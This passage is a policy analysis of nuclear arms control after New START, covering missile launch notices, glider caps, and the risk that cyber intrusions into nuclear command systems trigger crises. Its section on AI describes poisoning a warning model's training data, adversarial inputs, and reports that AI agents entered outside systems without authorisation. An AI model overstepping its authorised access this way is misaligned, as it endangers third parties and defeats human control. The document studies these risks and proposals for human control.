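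The monitoring had gaps. Each side had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuel missile left the factory, but this rule did not apply to Avangard's SS-19 rocket, which uses liquid fuel. The two sides could exchange telemetry, the data that a missile transmits during a test, for up to five launches a year, but in practice exchanged it for only one. The treaty also did not cover shorter-range systems, and China never joined.

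The two countries also disagreed about conventional gliders. Under Russia's law ratifying the treaty, long-range conventional strike weapons should count, and both sides should agree on how to count them before either deployed one. The United States thought it could deploy them while the talks continued.

Most of this monitoring stopped before the treaty expired. The State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025) records that Russia had refused to facilitate inspections since 2022. After suspending its participation in February 2023, Russia also stopped sending notifications, data updates and telemetry. Sokov (2026), in *End of New START*, therefore considers the 2023 suspension a more serious loss than the treaty's expiry on 5 February 2026, which made that loss permanent.

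Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026), Trump called for a new treaty instead, and Russia said on 11 February that it would observe the limits as long as the United States did. On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, an American assistant secretary of state, said he knew of no such agreement (RFE/RL's *New START*). Sokov thinks an informal arrangement would be largely symbolic without inspections but sees no disadvantage in it.

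Each country still has its own satellites, known as national technical means. They can photograph silos, bases and factory yards, and infrared sensors can detect most test launches. But they can't show whether a missile in a closed silo carries one glider or six ordinary warheads, or how many missiles are inside a building. They also work only if the other side doesn't interfere with them.

### Notice before a launch

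States can warn each other of missile tests without limiting their forces. Sokov points out that such measures are easier to negotiate than force limits, and that governments made major progress on them in the early 1980s, when relations were very hostile.

| Arrangement | Who takes part | What they announce | Does it cover gliders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 agreement | United States and Russia | Date, launch area and impact area of long-range missile launches, at least 24 hours ahead | Yes, if an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile carries them |
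| Hague Code of Conduct, 2002 | Over 140 states, but not China | Ballistic missile and space launches | The code doesn't mention them |
| China–Russia agreement, 2009 | China and Russia | Ballistic missile and space launches | Depends on whether the two treat the rocket as a ballistic missile |
| China's own notices | Countries that China chooses | What China chooses | No commitment |

The Hague Code is voluntary and covers ballistic missiles. A glider follows a ballistic path only until it re-enters the atmosphere, so a government could claim that its glider isn't a ballistic missile and needs no launch notice. Drafters could close this gap by requiring notice for any rocket-launched weapon that flies farther than a set distance, whatever path it takes.

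China gave some countries notice before it fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024, and again before a submarine-launched test on 6 July 2026. New Zealand said the second launch came two hours after China informed Pacific nations (Hürriyet Daily News, *US leads international concern after China test-fires missile into Pacific*, 2026). The US State Department complained that it too received only a few hours' notice and that key details were missing (Frontado, *US says China gave only hours’ warning before Pacific submarine missile launch*, 2026). China's defence ministry said the notice showed its "openness and transparency" (Global Times, *China's advance notification of submarine missile launch test shows openness, transparency*, 2026).

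Two hours' notice is enough to prevent a false alarm if it reaches the right people, as Norway's notice in 1995 apparently did not. A regular arrangement would help by fixing the channel, contents and deadline for each notice. The State Department asked China for such an arrangement covering long-range missile and space launches, according to *China 'successfully' tests strategic missile from submarine over Pacific Ocean* (Khaliq and Gokce, 2026).

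A small opening for this came in November, when Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. *From declaration to feasibility*, a commentary from the European Council on Foreign Relations, suggests a three-way launch notification agreement as one of the more feasible next steps. China could also open a round-the-clock risk reduction centre like those in Washington and Moscow, which the United States used on 11 September 2001 to reassure Russia about the US military alert.

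A notice of a glider test should include the planned flight corridor, because a glider can turn far from the line between its launch site and its target. Tracking satellites could then check whether the glider stayed inside the corridor. A tracking error of 50 km wouldn't matter if the corridor were several hundred kilometres wide, so the data needn't be precise enough for interception.

Notices could cover more than tests. Devyatkin (2026), in *Strategic Prudence and Extending New START*, wants the United States and Russia to resume notifying each other of nuclear force movements and exercises, and to add transparency measures for novel weapons. Sokov would also have governments announce unusual concentrations of long-range conventional weapons, which a rival might mistake for preparations for a first strike. Such notices would suit truck-mounted gliders, although a government that wanted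 to threaten a rival might prefer to keep that rival uncertain.

### How many gliders would be too many?

A numerical limit should depend on what a certain number of gliders could do. In a hypothetical case, a country directs its nuclear forces from 30 sites, and an attacker wants to destroy all of them before anyone can send an order. Each glider has a 70% chance of completing the whole kill chain, meaning that it launches, arrives, hits its site and destroys it. If *n* gliders are aimed at each site and their failures are independent, the chance of destroying all 30 is:

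P(all destroyed) = [1 − (1 − 0.7)ⁿ]³⁰

| Gliders per site | Total gliders | Chance of destroying any one site | Chance of destroying all 30 | Average number of surviving sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 70% | 0.002% | 9 |
| 2 | 60 | 91% | 6% | 2.7 |
| 3 | 90 | 97% | 44% | 0.8 |
| 4 | 120 | 99% | 78% | 0.2 |

The attack would almost certainly leave at least one site able to order retaliation if it used 60 gliders, but would more likely than not destroy every site if it used about 97. A cap of 60 would therefore make a real difference. Russia reportedly planned to build that many Avangards, according to Vaddi. The United States could put 24 Dark Eagles on the launchers of three full batteries, but a cap would have to count stored missiles too, because crews can reload the launchers.

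The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. If each glider had a 90% chance of success, 60 of them would destroy all 30 sites 74% of the time, so better gliders would help the attacker almost as much as doubling the number of gliders. If a country depended on only five sites, 10 gliders with a 70% chance each would destroy them all 62% of the time, so no realistic cap would protect it.

The number of gliders needed also depends on whether they fail independently. If a shared software fault meant that the gliders either all worked perfectly or all failed, just 30 would have a 70% chance of destroying every site.

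A cap on gliders alone would also leave countries free to hit the same sites with other weapons. ECFR mentions a proposal for the United States, Russia and China to observe New START's limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers voluntarily. China might accept this limit because it is unlikely to reach 700, but each country could still build hundreds of gliders within that total. In a new treaty, Vaddi and Acton would count every ground-launched intercontinental glider, whether nuclear or conventional, together with ballistic missiles.

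Counting gliders and ordinary warheads together also avoids encouraging Russia to put more warheads on each missile. A strict cap on gliders alone could lead it to replace one Avangard with six ordinary warheads on the same rocket. Vaddi and Acton warn that silo missiles with several warheads are tempting targets in a crisis, which puts pressure on their owner to fire them early.

### Limits on tests, locations and bases

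Since accuracy matters nearly as much as numbers, states could limit flight tests. Suppose an attacker's glider has succeeded in seven of ten tests. At 95% confidence, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. If the attacker aimed three gliders at each of the 30 sites, its chance of destroying every site would be anywhere from less than 0.01% to about 99%. A sensible leader wouldn't start a nuclear war on those odds. But the country under threat doesn't know the true rate either, and it may assume the rate is 93%.

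Infrared satellites can detect test launches, so a limit on testing would be fairly easy to monitor. It would be harder to negotiate because it would favour whoever tested first. The United States would be unlikely to agree to stop testing Dark Eagle before tests have shown that the missile works.

**Deployment zones** would keep hypersonic gliders far enough away to give the other side time to react. The United States would have to keep its Dark Eagle missiles out of Germany, France, Britain and most of Italy to put Moscow beyond their 2,800 km range. Satellites might detect a battery arriving, but crews could bring truck-mounted launchers back within days, so a zone would help more in peacetime than in a crisis. A zone would also do little against longer-range weapons, since Russia could move its Oreshnik missiles well to the east and still reach much of Europe.

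The 1987 INF Treaty avoided the problem by eliminating all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles of intermediate range, wherever they were based. Inspectors only had to find one such missile to prove a violation. The United States left the treaty in 2019, and both it and Russia have since fielded weapons in this range.

If nuclear and conventional gliders were kept at separate bases, a warning crew could use the launch site to make a better guess about which type of warhead a glider carried. Vaddi and Acton propose a similar separation at sea, where ships and submarines with long-range nuclear gliders would carry no long-range conventional cruise missiles or gliders. Inspectors could check that a conventional base had no nuclear warheads, which requires less access than counting the warheads at a nuclear base.

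Separation would burden some countries more than others. The United States isn't known to be developing nuclear gliders, so it would give up little, while China might have to reveal whether its DF-17 has a nuclear role. Separation would also show an attacker where the nuclear gliders are. For a small force, that loss of concealment could outweigh the benefit of a clearer warning.

### Could anyone detect cheating in time?

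In the hypothetical case, a state would need 97 gliders for a better-than-even chance of destroying all 30 sites. At a given production rate, the further the cap is below 97, the longer the state would have to cheat to reach that number. The Congressional Research Service estimated that Russia was adding fewer than 10 intercontinental missiles to its force each year. The Soviet Union produced dozens a year in the 1980s.

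| Cap | Extra gliders needed | Time at 10 a year | Time at 40 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 37 | 3.7 years | 11 months |
| 80 | 17 | 1.7 years | 5 months |
| 90 | 7 | 8 months | 2 months |

A cap just below the dangerous number would leave inspectors very little time. The table also applies only to a state that starts at the cap with no hidden stock.

How quickly others noticed would depend on how the gliders were hidden. If each of the 37 extra gliders had an independent 5% chance of being seen in a given year, the chance of someone seeing at least one would be 85%. If the state kept them all in one tunnel, the chance might be only 5%. Inspections like New START's would raise these odds. Inspectors could check missiles' identifiers at declared bases, so the state would have to keep its illegal missiles elsewhere, and the secret storage, transport and crews this required could each give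 it away. Satellites alone would have more trouble, because an extra missile looks the same as a legal one.

The threatened country also doesn't have to match the build-up. If it added ten command sites that were equally hard to destroy, bringing the total to 40, the chance that 97 gliders would destroy every site would fall from about 50% to 7%. Mobile command posts might do this at lower cost than new bunkers, and the country could prepare them without anyone else's agreement. Unlike Golden Dome's interceptors, they wouldn't threaten any country's ability to retaliate.

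## How could a cyber intrusion set off a nuclear crisis?

Extra command sites would make it harder for an attacker to cut off a country's nuclear orders with missiles. But every site depends on computers and communication links, which an intruder might corrupt or shut down without destroying anything. No publicly confirmed cyber attack has disabled a nuclear command system. Specialists worry at least as much that a government will wrongly believe such an attack is under way and react to it as they do about a real attack.

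A cyber intrusion could set off a nuclear crisis even if the intruder thought of it as routine spying. Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, calls this inadvertent escalation, which results from military operations or threats that nobody intended to be escalatory.

### Four routes from an intrusion to a crisis

| What the intrusion does | What officials see | What they might wrongly conclude | What could correct them |
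|---|---|---|---|
| Inserts false data | An attack that isn't happening | They must launch before it lands | A sensor the intruder can't reach, or the absence of explosions |
| Removes data | A quiet screen during a real attack, or a dead one in peacetime | Nothing is happening, or the enemy is hiding an attack | A second source, if they know the first has failed |
| Breaks links | Orders that nobody acknowledges | They will soon lose control of their weapons | Another way to reach the forces |
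| Nothing yet | An unknown program in the network | The enemy is about to disable the system | Slow technical work, and perhaps nothing |

An intruder who inserted false data could cause the same kind of alarm as the faulty chip of 1980, but with fewer clues that the alarm was false. Conflicting numbers at the command posts helped reveal that fault, but an intruder who understood the system could make the numbers match. Acton cites Stuxnet, a program reportedly developed by the United States and Israel, which damaged Iranian centrifuges while showing the operators falsely reassuring readings.

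Two kinds of sensor protect against this only if the intruder can't get into both feeds. Suppose the chance of a real attack on a given day is one in a million, as in the earlier example, and the chance that an intruder fakes an attack in both feeds is the same. An alarm from both sensors is then about as likely to be fake as real, however rarely the sensors make mistakes. A nuclear rival would have little reason to fake its own attack, since the victim might retaliate. But a third party might fake one, and the victim could blame the wrong country.

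Missing data can mislead officers because they normally treat a lack of detections as evidence against an attack. In the earlier example, a satellite alarm was about 100 times less likely to be real if a working radar detected nothing. An officer who doesn't know that an intruder has cut the radar feed will wrongly discount the alarm by the same factor. If the enemy cut the feed to hide an attack, her error is even larger. A warning display should at least show "no data" differently from "no detection".

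Broken communication links create a different fear, that a state will lose its nuclear weapons unless it uses them. Acton thinks a permanent "kill switch" for an enemy's nuclear command is fanciful, because states have several communication systems and, with enough time, could find ways to send orders without electronics. He expects a cyber attack to act at best as a "pause button". But a pause could still give the attacker time to destroy more weapons, and leaders who feared this might use a few nuclear weapons to frighten the opponent into backing down.

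Fear of hacking can also do harm in peacetime. A government might remove the electronic locks on its weapons because it thinks hackers could use the locks to disable them. It might also let lower-level officers launch if they lose contact with the capital. Those officers could then mistake a local communications fault for the attack they had orders to answer.

### Why spying looks like preparation for attack

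Unlike a missile, which a country can build and test entirely on its own territory, a powerful cyber attack usually has to be prepared inside the victim's network. There the intruder learns how the network works and secures a way back in. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), a study of a possible crisis between the United States and China, explains that spies need the same access. They may even use it to gather the same information.

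An intruder's purpose can also change after the break-in. There is some evidence that the operation behind Ukraine's 2015 blackout began as espionage and later became an attack. So even if investigators correctly identified an intrusion as spying last month, they couldn't be sure of its purpose today.

Acton adds that even if the victim proves that a program can only copy files, the same intruder could bring in something destructive through the weakness that let the program in, until the victim repairs that weakness. Finding and repairing it takes time, and in a crisis leaders may have to decide before this work is finished.

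An intruder's motive might be defensive. Each side in a crisis wants to know whether the other is preparing to launch, and the most useful information may be in the other's nuclear networks. But the intruder can't easily reassure the victim, because admitting to the operation would probably end it, and the victim would have little reason to believe it was harmless.

Timing makes the misunderstanding more likely. Preparing a cyber attack can take months or years, so a state that wants the option has to start in peacetime. Once a crisis begins, its rival searches its networks harder and may discover an old intrusion just when it most fears an attack.

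A hypothetical calculation shows how much a crisis can affect the way officers interpret an intrusion. Suppose they find an unknown program that has started sending more messages than usual. Suppose also that 60% of programs meant for an attack do this at some point, compared with 30% of those meant for spying. In peacetime, the officers might assume that one intrusion in 20 is preparation for an attack, and the extra messages should raise their estimate from 5% to about 10%. In a crisis, they might start from one in three, and the same messages would raise it to 50%. The officers know no more about the program in the second case, and their estimate is higher only because they were more afraid when they found it.

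American policy recognises that a victim may mistake spying for preparation for an attack, according to *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield*. The Chinese writings it examines recognise that the two are hard to tell apart but don't discuss how confusing them could lead to escalation. China may have considered this danger in private, but the United States can't assume it has.

### Entanglement and the radar at Fylingdales

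Entanglement makes a similar mistake possible in a conventional war. In *Escalation Through Entanglement*, Acton (2018) argues that non-nuclear weapons increasingly threaten satellites and other equipment that serve both nuclear and conventional forces, even in space or far from the fighting.

The early warning radar at Fylingdales, in England, for example, can help confirm a nuclear missile attack on the United States. In *For Better or for Worse* (2019), Acton also identified it as the only radar in the American ballistic missile warning network likely to play a significant part in defending against conventional missiles.

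Suppose that Russia and NATO are fighting a conventional war in Europe. The early warning radar at Fylingdales tracks Russian conventional missiles, which helps NATO shoot them down, so Russia disables it with a cyber attack. Russian planners may only want to get more missiles through. But American officers have lost one of the sensors that would confirm a nuclear attack. They might conclude that Russia wants to weaken American missile defences, which rely on early warning data, before it launches nuclear weapons. Acton calls this a "misinterpreted warning".

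The United States might respond with nuclear threats or a higher alert level, which Russia could in turn misread. The Pentagon's 2018 nuclear policy review kept open the option of a nuclear response to non-nuclear attacks on nuclear command and warning systems. The threat was meant to deter such attacks, but Acton considers it disproportionate and thinks an adversary might dismiss it as a bluff.

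Losing one radar would not blind the United States, which also has other radars and satellites. But Acton points out that cost-cutting since the Cold War has left its nuclear command system with fewer backups, and that more of the remaining equipment serves both nuclear and conventional forces. A misreading would also become more plausible if several systems failed in the same week of fighting.

Hypersonic weapons could extend this problem to Russia and China. Acton wrote in 2019 that if the United States deployed conventional gliders, Russia and perhaps China would use their early warning satellites to detect them. The United States would then have a reason to attack those satellites in a conventional war, even though they also warn of nuclear attack. The US Army has now equipped its first Dark Eagle battery, so this is already a current problem.

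Separating nuclear systems from conventional ones makes an accidental attack on them less likely, but Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, argues that it also lets an attacker be more certain of what it is hitting. If the nuclear network also depends on a few large hubs, a deliberate disabling attack becomes more tempting. She finds that separate networks with many small hubs and paths would be the most resilient, but also the most expensive and least efficient. A state that can't afford them has to choose between making an accidental attack on its nuclear systems less likely and making a deliberate one harder.

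Russian specialists disagree about how vulnerable their command system is to cyber attack. Acton quotes three, including a former general in the missile forces, who think its isolation probably protects it. Another considers cyber weapons "probably the most dangerous development" because they might paralyse the whole system. Arbatov, Dvorkin and Topychkanov, in *Entanglement*, think politicians and military experts in Russia and elsewhere underestimate the risk because they assume any escalation would be deliberate.

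### Would leaders wait for more evidence?

There is a good case that people would respond cautiously to a false alarm caused by a cyber intrusion. War on the Rocks points out that the officers who faced the false alarms of 1979 and 1983 waited long enough to find the mistake, but adds that nothing guarantees the same outcome next time. Schneider finds that people have so far been very cautious about nuclear false alarms, especially when they suspect a cyber problem. Studies of real cyber attacks, along with surveys and simulations, have found little connection between cyber operations and escalation. Most cyber attacks do limited damage and kill nobody, so leaders can often ignore them.

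However, none of the real cases was a military crisis between great powers. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* notes that there had been no such crisis since the United States and China began developing cyber weapons in the mid-2000s. It concludes that the risk can't be dismissed, but accepts that its evidence could support the opposite view.

Waiting about half an hour is enough to disprove a false report of missiles, because nothing lands, but no set wait can rule out a suspected cyber intrusion. Acton observes that a state which doesn't expect to detect a sophisticated attack could believe it is under attack without any sign of one. Ordinary faults may then seem to confirm the suspicion, and the technicians responsible for a fault may prefer to blame a foreign hacker.

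The best experimental evidence comes from a war game with 580 players in 115 teams, reported in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* by Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023). Each team of four to six people played the cabinet of an invented nuclear state. In the first crisis, a rival of equal strength took over a disputed region. In the second, the rival invaded, mobilised its nuclear forces and considered using them first.

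The researchers varied only what teams knew about cyber weapons. Some teams learned that they could probably stop the rival from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown period, and some learned that the rival could do this to them. The rest learned both or neither.

| What the team was told | Nuclear alert in the first crisis | Nuclear use in the second crisis |
|---|---|---|
| It could disable the rival's NC3, and its own was safe | 41% | 21% |
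| Each side could disable the other's | 38% | 11% |
| Only the rival could do so | 28% | 0% |
| Neither side could do so | 28% | 0% |

Many players on the teams in the third row said the vulnerability made them more restrained, partly because they doubted that their own weapons would work. This counts against the idea that vulnerability makes people strike first. The teams with a cyber weapon took more risks. In the second crisis, 82% of the teams with only the weapon used it, as did 92% of those with both the weapon and the vulnerability. Just over 30% of the teams without the weapon still included an attack on the rival's NC3 in their plans.

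Many teams combined the cyber attack with strikes on the rival's nuclear forces by aircraft or special forces. Forty-three teams discussed disabling the rival's nuclear forces in their written plans for the second crisis, and all but four of them included the cyber attack. Players were confident in the cyber attack even though the briefing described it as uncertain. They also tended to play down the same uncertainty about their own vulnerability.

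Vulnerability had a slower and less visible effect. Some teams responded by automating retaliation or letting lower-ranking commanders launch. One told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on its NC3, and planned to announce this to the rival. Under that order, a cyber attack alone, or a fault that a commander mistook for one, could start a nuclear war.

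The nuclear use figures come from few cases. No team used nuclear weapons in the first crisis, and teams used them in only 9% of games in the second, or about ten teams at most. The difference between 21% and 11% could easily be due to chance. The teams also faced no live opponent, and the researchers deliberately made the cyber weapon more powerful than a real one is likely to be.

More importantly, the game tested only the fear of broken links. Players read about their vulnerability in a briefing, but they didn't see a false attack on a screen or find an unexplained program and have to guess its purpose. The game is therefore good evidence against the simple claim that vulnerable states will rush to strike, but it can't show that they would stay calm in those other situations.

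### What AI adds

A trained model gives an intruder new things to corrupt. The intruder could tamper with the examples the model learns from so that it later misreads a certain kind of signal, or design an input that the model misclassifies even though the software is working normally. In either case, officers might find nothing wrong with the sensors.

Thousands of error-free trials on ordinary days offer little protection against an attacker, because an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random. If the model makes one unusual mistake that testers missed, the attacker can look for it and use it at the worst moment.

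It may also be hard to tell sabotage from an ordinary failure. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a study for the British Foreign Office, analyses five scenarios and finds that this ambiguity creates opportunities for miscalculation and mistrust. Engineers in 1980 could remove a faulty chip and test it. Investigators would find it harder to explain why an AI model without readable rules had suddenly produced a warning of 200 missiles, and whether anyone had caused it.

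Schneider considers attacks on trust in data the most dangerous kind. Modern warning networks have so many sensors that disabling one may achieve little, and AI can make the networks harder to fool by comparing readings and discarding bad ones. But this comparison happens in a few central hubs, using algorithms that operators may not fully understand. If officers learn that someone has altered even a little of the data there, they may stop trusting any of it and so lose the evidence they need to dismiss a false alarm.

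AI could also speed up intrusions. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* assumed that a state that waited for a crisis before preparing a complex cyber attack would almost certainly be too late. If AI shortens that preparation from months to days, officers could no longer assume that a recent intrusion was not yet dangerous. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that cyber attacks could secretly compromise a country before a confrontation. Both sides might then expect to win.

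Automated defences could lead to conflict even without a successful attack. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University describes a scenario in which one country's defensive AI responds to suspicious activity, and the other country mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports his concern that such exchanges could escalate too quickly for people to intervene.

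An AI agent might also enter a nuclear network without being told to. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their agents had entered real outside systems without authorisation. OpenAI did so in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), and Anthropic in a July statement that Anadolu Agency covered in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Nuclear command networks are probably much harder to enter, but if an agent did get in, the victim would have to work out which country it came from and whether a government had ordered the intrusion. According to The Straits Times, American and Chinese experts think leaders might have only minutes to judge this. A government that truthfully denied ordering the intrusion might not be believed.

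### What has happened so far

The public record shows weaknesses near nuclear command systems, but little about the systems themselves. *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (US Government Accountability Office, 2018) reported that Pentagon testers routinely found serious flaws in weapons under development. The testers took control of some systems using fairly simple methods and mostly went unnoticed. The public report doesn't identify the systems, so it can't show that any nuclear command network had the same flaws.

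Intruders have also breached the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American nuclear warheads. In December 2020 its parent, the Department of Energy, said that the SolarWinds intruders had entered only business networks. Another breach, in July 2025, used a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software and, according to the department, affected very few systems. Business networks can hold useful information about staff and suppliers, but access to them does not by itself allow an intruder to block a launch order.

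The lack of a confirmed attack on NC3 is only weakly reassuring. Governments would have strong reasons to keep an attack secret, and Schneider and her colleagues found no large collection of cases to study. In Acton's most extreme example, a state discovers an attack only when it tries to launch its weapons and can't.

An equipment fault, not hackers, caused the best-known loss of contact with nuclear missiles. In October 2010, launch crews at a base in Wyoming lost contact with 50 Minuteman missiles, a ninth of the American land-based force, for most of an hour. It happened on a quiet day, and engineers had time to look for the cause. In a war with Russia, officers might have had to decide what had caused the outage before engineers could tell them.

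## What rules and safeguards could prevent cyber interference?

A government that finds an unknown program in its warning network during a crisis has to guess the program's purpose when it is most afraid. Rival states could make such discoveries rarer by promising to stay out of each other's networks. Each state can also build its own network so that officers can judge a warning correctly without knowing what the program was for.

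### Four possible pledges

| Pledge | What it bans | Could the victim detect a breach? | Why a state might refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cyber attack on NC3 | Disabling or corrupting the system, but not spying on it | Often, once something fails, but it may look like an ordinary fault | It plans to disable enemy missiles before launch |
| No intrusion into NC3 | Attacks and spying | Only by finding the program, whose purpose would then not matter | It wants to know when the enemy is preparing to launch |
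| No AI-run operation against NC3 without a human order | Operations that an AI starts by itself | Hardly, since the code doesn't show who ordered it | It wants its agents to act faster than people can approve |
| Special restraint for shared systems | Attacks on a radar that serves both nuclear and conventional forces, for example | Often, but it may look like an ordinary fault | Those systems help the enemy fight a conventional war |

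The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Reducing Cyber Risks to Nuclear Weapons* (2023) sets out proposals from unofficial talks between American and Russian specialists. They include a promise by both countries not to interfere with nuclear weapons or their command, delivery and warning systems. The specialists accepted that verifying such a promise with high confidence might be impossible. If the promise covers only attacks, it also leaves spies free to gain most of the access that an attacker needs, so a state could comply for years and still be able to attack at short notice.

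The United States has a clear reason to refuse. Jiang (2026), in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, describes the US "left-of-launch" strategy, which aims to stop enemy missiles before they take off, partly by using cyber operations to cut their command links. A president who feared a launch from North Korea would want that option, because it might save a city that missile defences couldn't. Washington could make the promise to China alone and keep the option against North Korea, but Chinese officers would know that the tools and trained crews still existed.

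Under a ban on all intrusions, the victim would not have to prove what a program was for. In a 2021 joint report, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and a Shanghai research institute considered three versions of such a ban. The United States and China could agree on a general description of the core parts of an NC3 system, or each could give the other a list of its own core parts. The third version would leave the core parts undefined. A country that found an intruder in a part it considered core would notify the other and expect it to withdraw at once.

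A general description would leave room for argument about shared systems. A list would show hackers where to look, and might suggest that they were free to attack everything else. Notifying the intruder would protect more secrets, but the victim would have to reveal that it had found the program and know whom to notify. Chinese participants generally welcomed such measures, while the Americans mostly thought them inadvisable or impractical. Both countries would give up intelligence that might show whether the other was about to launch.

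A ban on spying could also make the remaining intrusions more frightening. In the earlier peacetime example, one intrusion in 20 was preparation for an attack. Suppose a ban stops 15 of the 19 spying operations but not the one preparing for an attack. Officers would have at most five programs to find instead of 20, but the chance that any one of them was meant for an attack would rise from 5% to 20%. The ban may still be worthwhile, because officers could make a mistake each time they find a program.

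Governments could probably most easily accept a rule that forbids an AI agent to attack NC3 unless a person has ordered the attack. The specialists' proposals go further and also cover operations without AI. The Carnegie Endowment report suggests requiring approval by senior leaders, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative wants the same level of approval as for nuclear use, which in the United States means the president.

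A leader who had to approve each cyber operation could question both the officials who run these operations and those responsible for NC3. According to the Carnegie Endowment report, the two groups work in separate, secretive communities, so neither fully understands the risks. The law and policy journal Just Security also suggests that cyber operations have rarely caused serious escalation partly because people have controlled them and calibrated them carefully.

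A state that plans to disable enemy missiles would lose little under this rule, since its leader could still order the attack. Agencies that want to act quickly would object more. Kraprayoon and Ee, in *When AI runs the operations*, note that the United States promised in its March 2026 cyber strategy to use AI agents for "network defense and disruption".

The rule would also need to define what counts as an order. Suppose a commander tells an agent in January to map every military network it can reach, and in June it enters a warning centre. The commander ordered the operation in one sense, but nobody decided to enter that centre. A useful rule would require a new order before an agent entered anything that might be part of NC3. Outsiders still could not tell whether the attacker had followed the rule.

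Restraint towards shared systems would matter most in a conventional war, when a radar like the one at Fylingdales becomes a tempting target. Jiang wants the United States and China to work out how to identify such systems and avoid attacks on them that could cause misunderstandings. The Carnegie Endowment report considers an agreement not to target satellites that are particularly important for NC3. A general whose missiles keep failing because a radar tracks them would find it hard to spare that radar. Restraint could also encourage countries to protect conventional radars by connecting them to their nuclear networks.

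None of these pledges can deter an attacker who expects someone else to take the blame. The Carnegie Endowment report describes an attack on the 2018 Winter Olympics using malware that contained forged signs of North Korean authorship. Investigators eventually traced it to Russian actors. In another case, Russian hackers reportedly took over Iranian hackers' tools and used them against targets in at least 35 countries.

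States could promise to control any group that works for them, operates from their territory or uses tools they developed. The American experts were more enthusiastic about this idea than the Chinese experts, who doubted that it was feasible in the current political environment. A 2026 US presidential memorandum has since complicated the idea. According to Just Security, it ordered a programme in which approved private organisations will conduct cyber operations under federal control. If one company's agent strayed into a Chinese warning network, the US government might truthfully say that no official had sent it there, but China could still reasonably hold the United States responsible.

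### What Sisson and Jiang propose

*Advancing human control of military AI*, published by the Brookings Institution in September 2026, contains an American set of proposals by Melanie Sisson of Brookings and a Chinese set by Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University. Both belong to an unofficial dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. The U.S. and Chinese governments were preparing official talks on AI, which Trump and Xi had agreed in May to launch, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026).

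Sisson and Jiang agree that no AI should attack the other country's nuclear command system on its own. The Straits Times reports that Sisson would let only people start an AI-enabled cyber attack on NC3 or on strategically important infrastructure. She fears that an AI agent might malfunction, exceed its instructions or come under an outsider's control. Jiang wants explicit red lines that forbid AI from attacking nuclear command systems autonomously or deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons. He would add protections for energy, finance and healthcare.

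Sisson and Jiang seem to differ on what a person may still order. Under Sisson's rule, an American president could order an AI-enabled attack on Chinese NC3, so the left-of-launch strategy could continue. Jiang's September red lines also concern autonomous attacks, but in May he had proposed that the two countries explore a broader commitment not to attack the AI systems in each other's NC3 at all, including by poisoning their data. That commitment would bar a president from ordering such an attack. It suits China, which has the smaller arsenal and more reason to fear that an attacker could disable it.

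An outsider can hardly know which parts of a secret network contain AI, so Jiang's commitment would have to cover the whole network to work. Jiang also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", because otherwise both governments could use the phrase while giving their machines very different degrees of autonomy.

The dialogue had discussed red lines before. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao called for security red lines that both countries would define and recognise, and supported Sisson's suggestion of starting with a hierarchy of risks. That seems practical, since the two sides could rank dangers without revealing how their networks work. Neither government had publicly endorsed the September proposals when they appeared.

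### Satellites and power grids as precedents

The *Treaty Between the USA and the USSR* (1972), better known as the ABM Treaty, limited missile defences. It also forbade each country to interfere with the satellites and other national technical means that the other used to check compliance. Later treaties, including New START, repeated the ban.

The ban largely held, but for reasons that apply less well to computer networks. Both countries depended on their satellites, so both stood to lose if interference became normal. A satellite's owner also usually notices when it stops sending pictures. And a satellite can't disable the silo it photographs, whereas a program that copies files from a launch network may need only one more step to disable that network. Each version of the ban was also tied to a particular treaty, so New START's version lapsed when the treaty expired in February 2026.

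The satellite precedent supports a narrower pledge against cyber interference with early warning satellites and their ground stations. Each country benefits if its rival can see that no attack is coming. A state would still be tempted to break this pledge if it wanted to strike first, or if the satellites were helping an enemy shoot down the state's conventional missiles.

The UN norm on critical infrastructure is broader, and states have followed it less closely. In 2015 a group of government experts, including Americans, Russians and Chinese, agreed that states should not use cyber operations to intentionally damage infrastructure that serves the public. The General Assembly endorsed their report that December. In the same month, hackers cut power to part of Ukraine, an attack the United States and Britain later blamed on Russian military intelligence. The norm is voluntary and has no inspectors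 and no agreed way to decide who has broken it.

The norm also covers a public power station more clearly than a nuclear command post. But the command post may need the power station, and the Carnegie Endowment report counts auxiliary systems such as power supplies as part of NC3. Obeying the norm would therefore protect nuclear command indirectly. Mutual accusations suggest little confidence in such restraint. Jiang mentions American allegations about several Chinese "Typhoon" hacking campaigns, and China's claim in October 2025 that the US National Security Agency had been attacking the country's National Time Service Center since 2022.

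### A hotline that somebody answers

Jiang proposes adding a dedicated US–China military hotline for AI incidents. According to The Straits Times, a government could use it to say that an unusual AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or under investigation before the other side treated it as a deliberate attack. For extreme cases, such as a cyber attack that paralyses power and communications, Jiang suggests new lines like CATALINK, a proposed crisis link that would keep working when ordinary networks failed.

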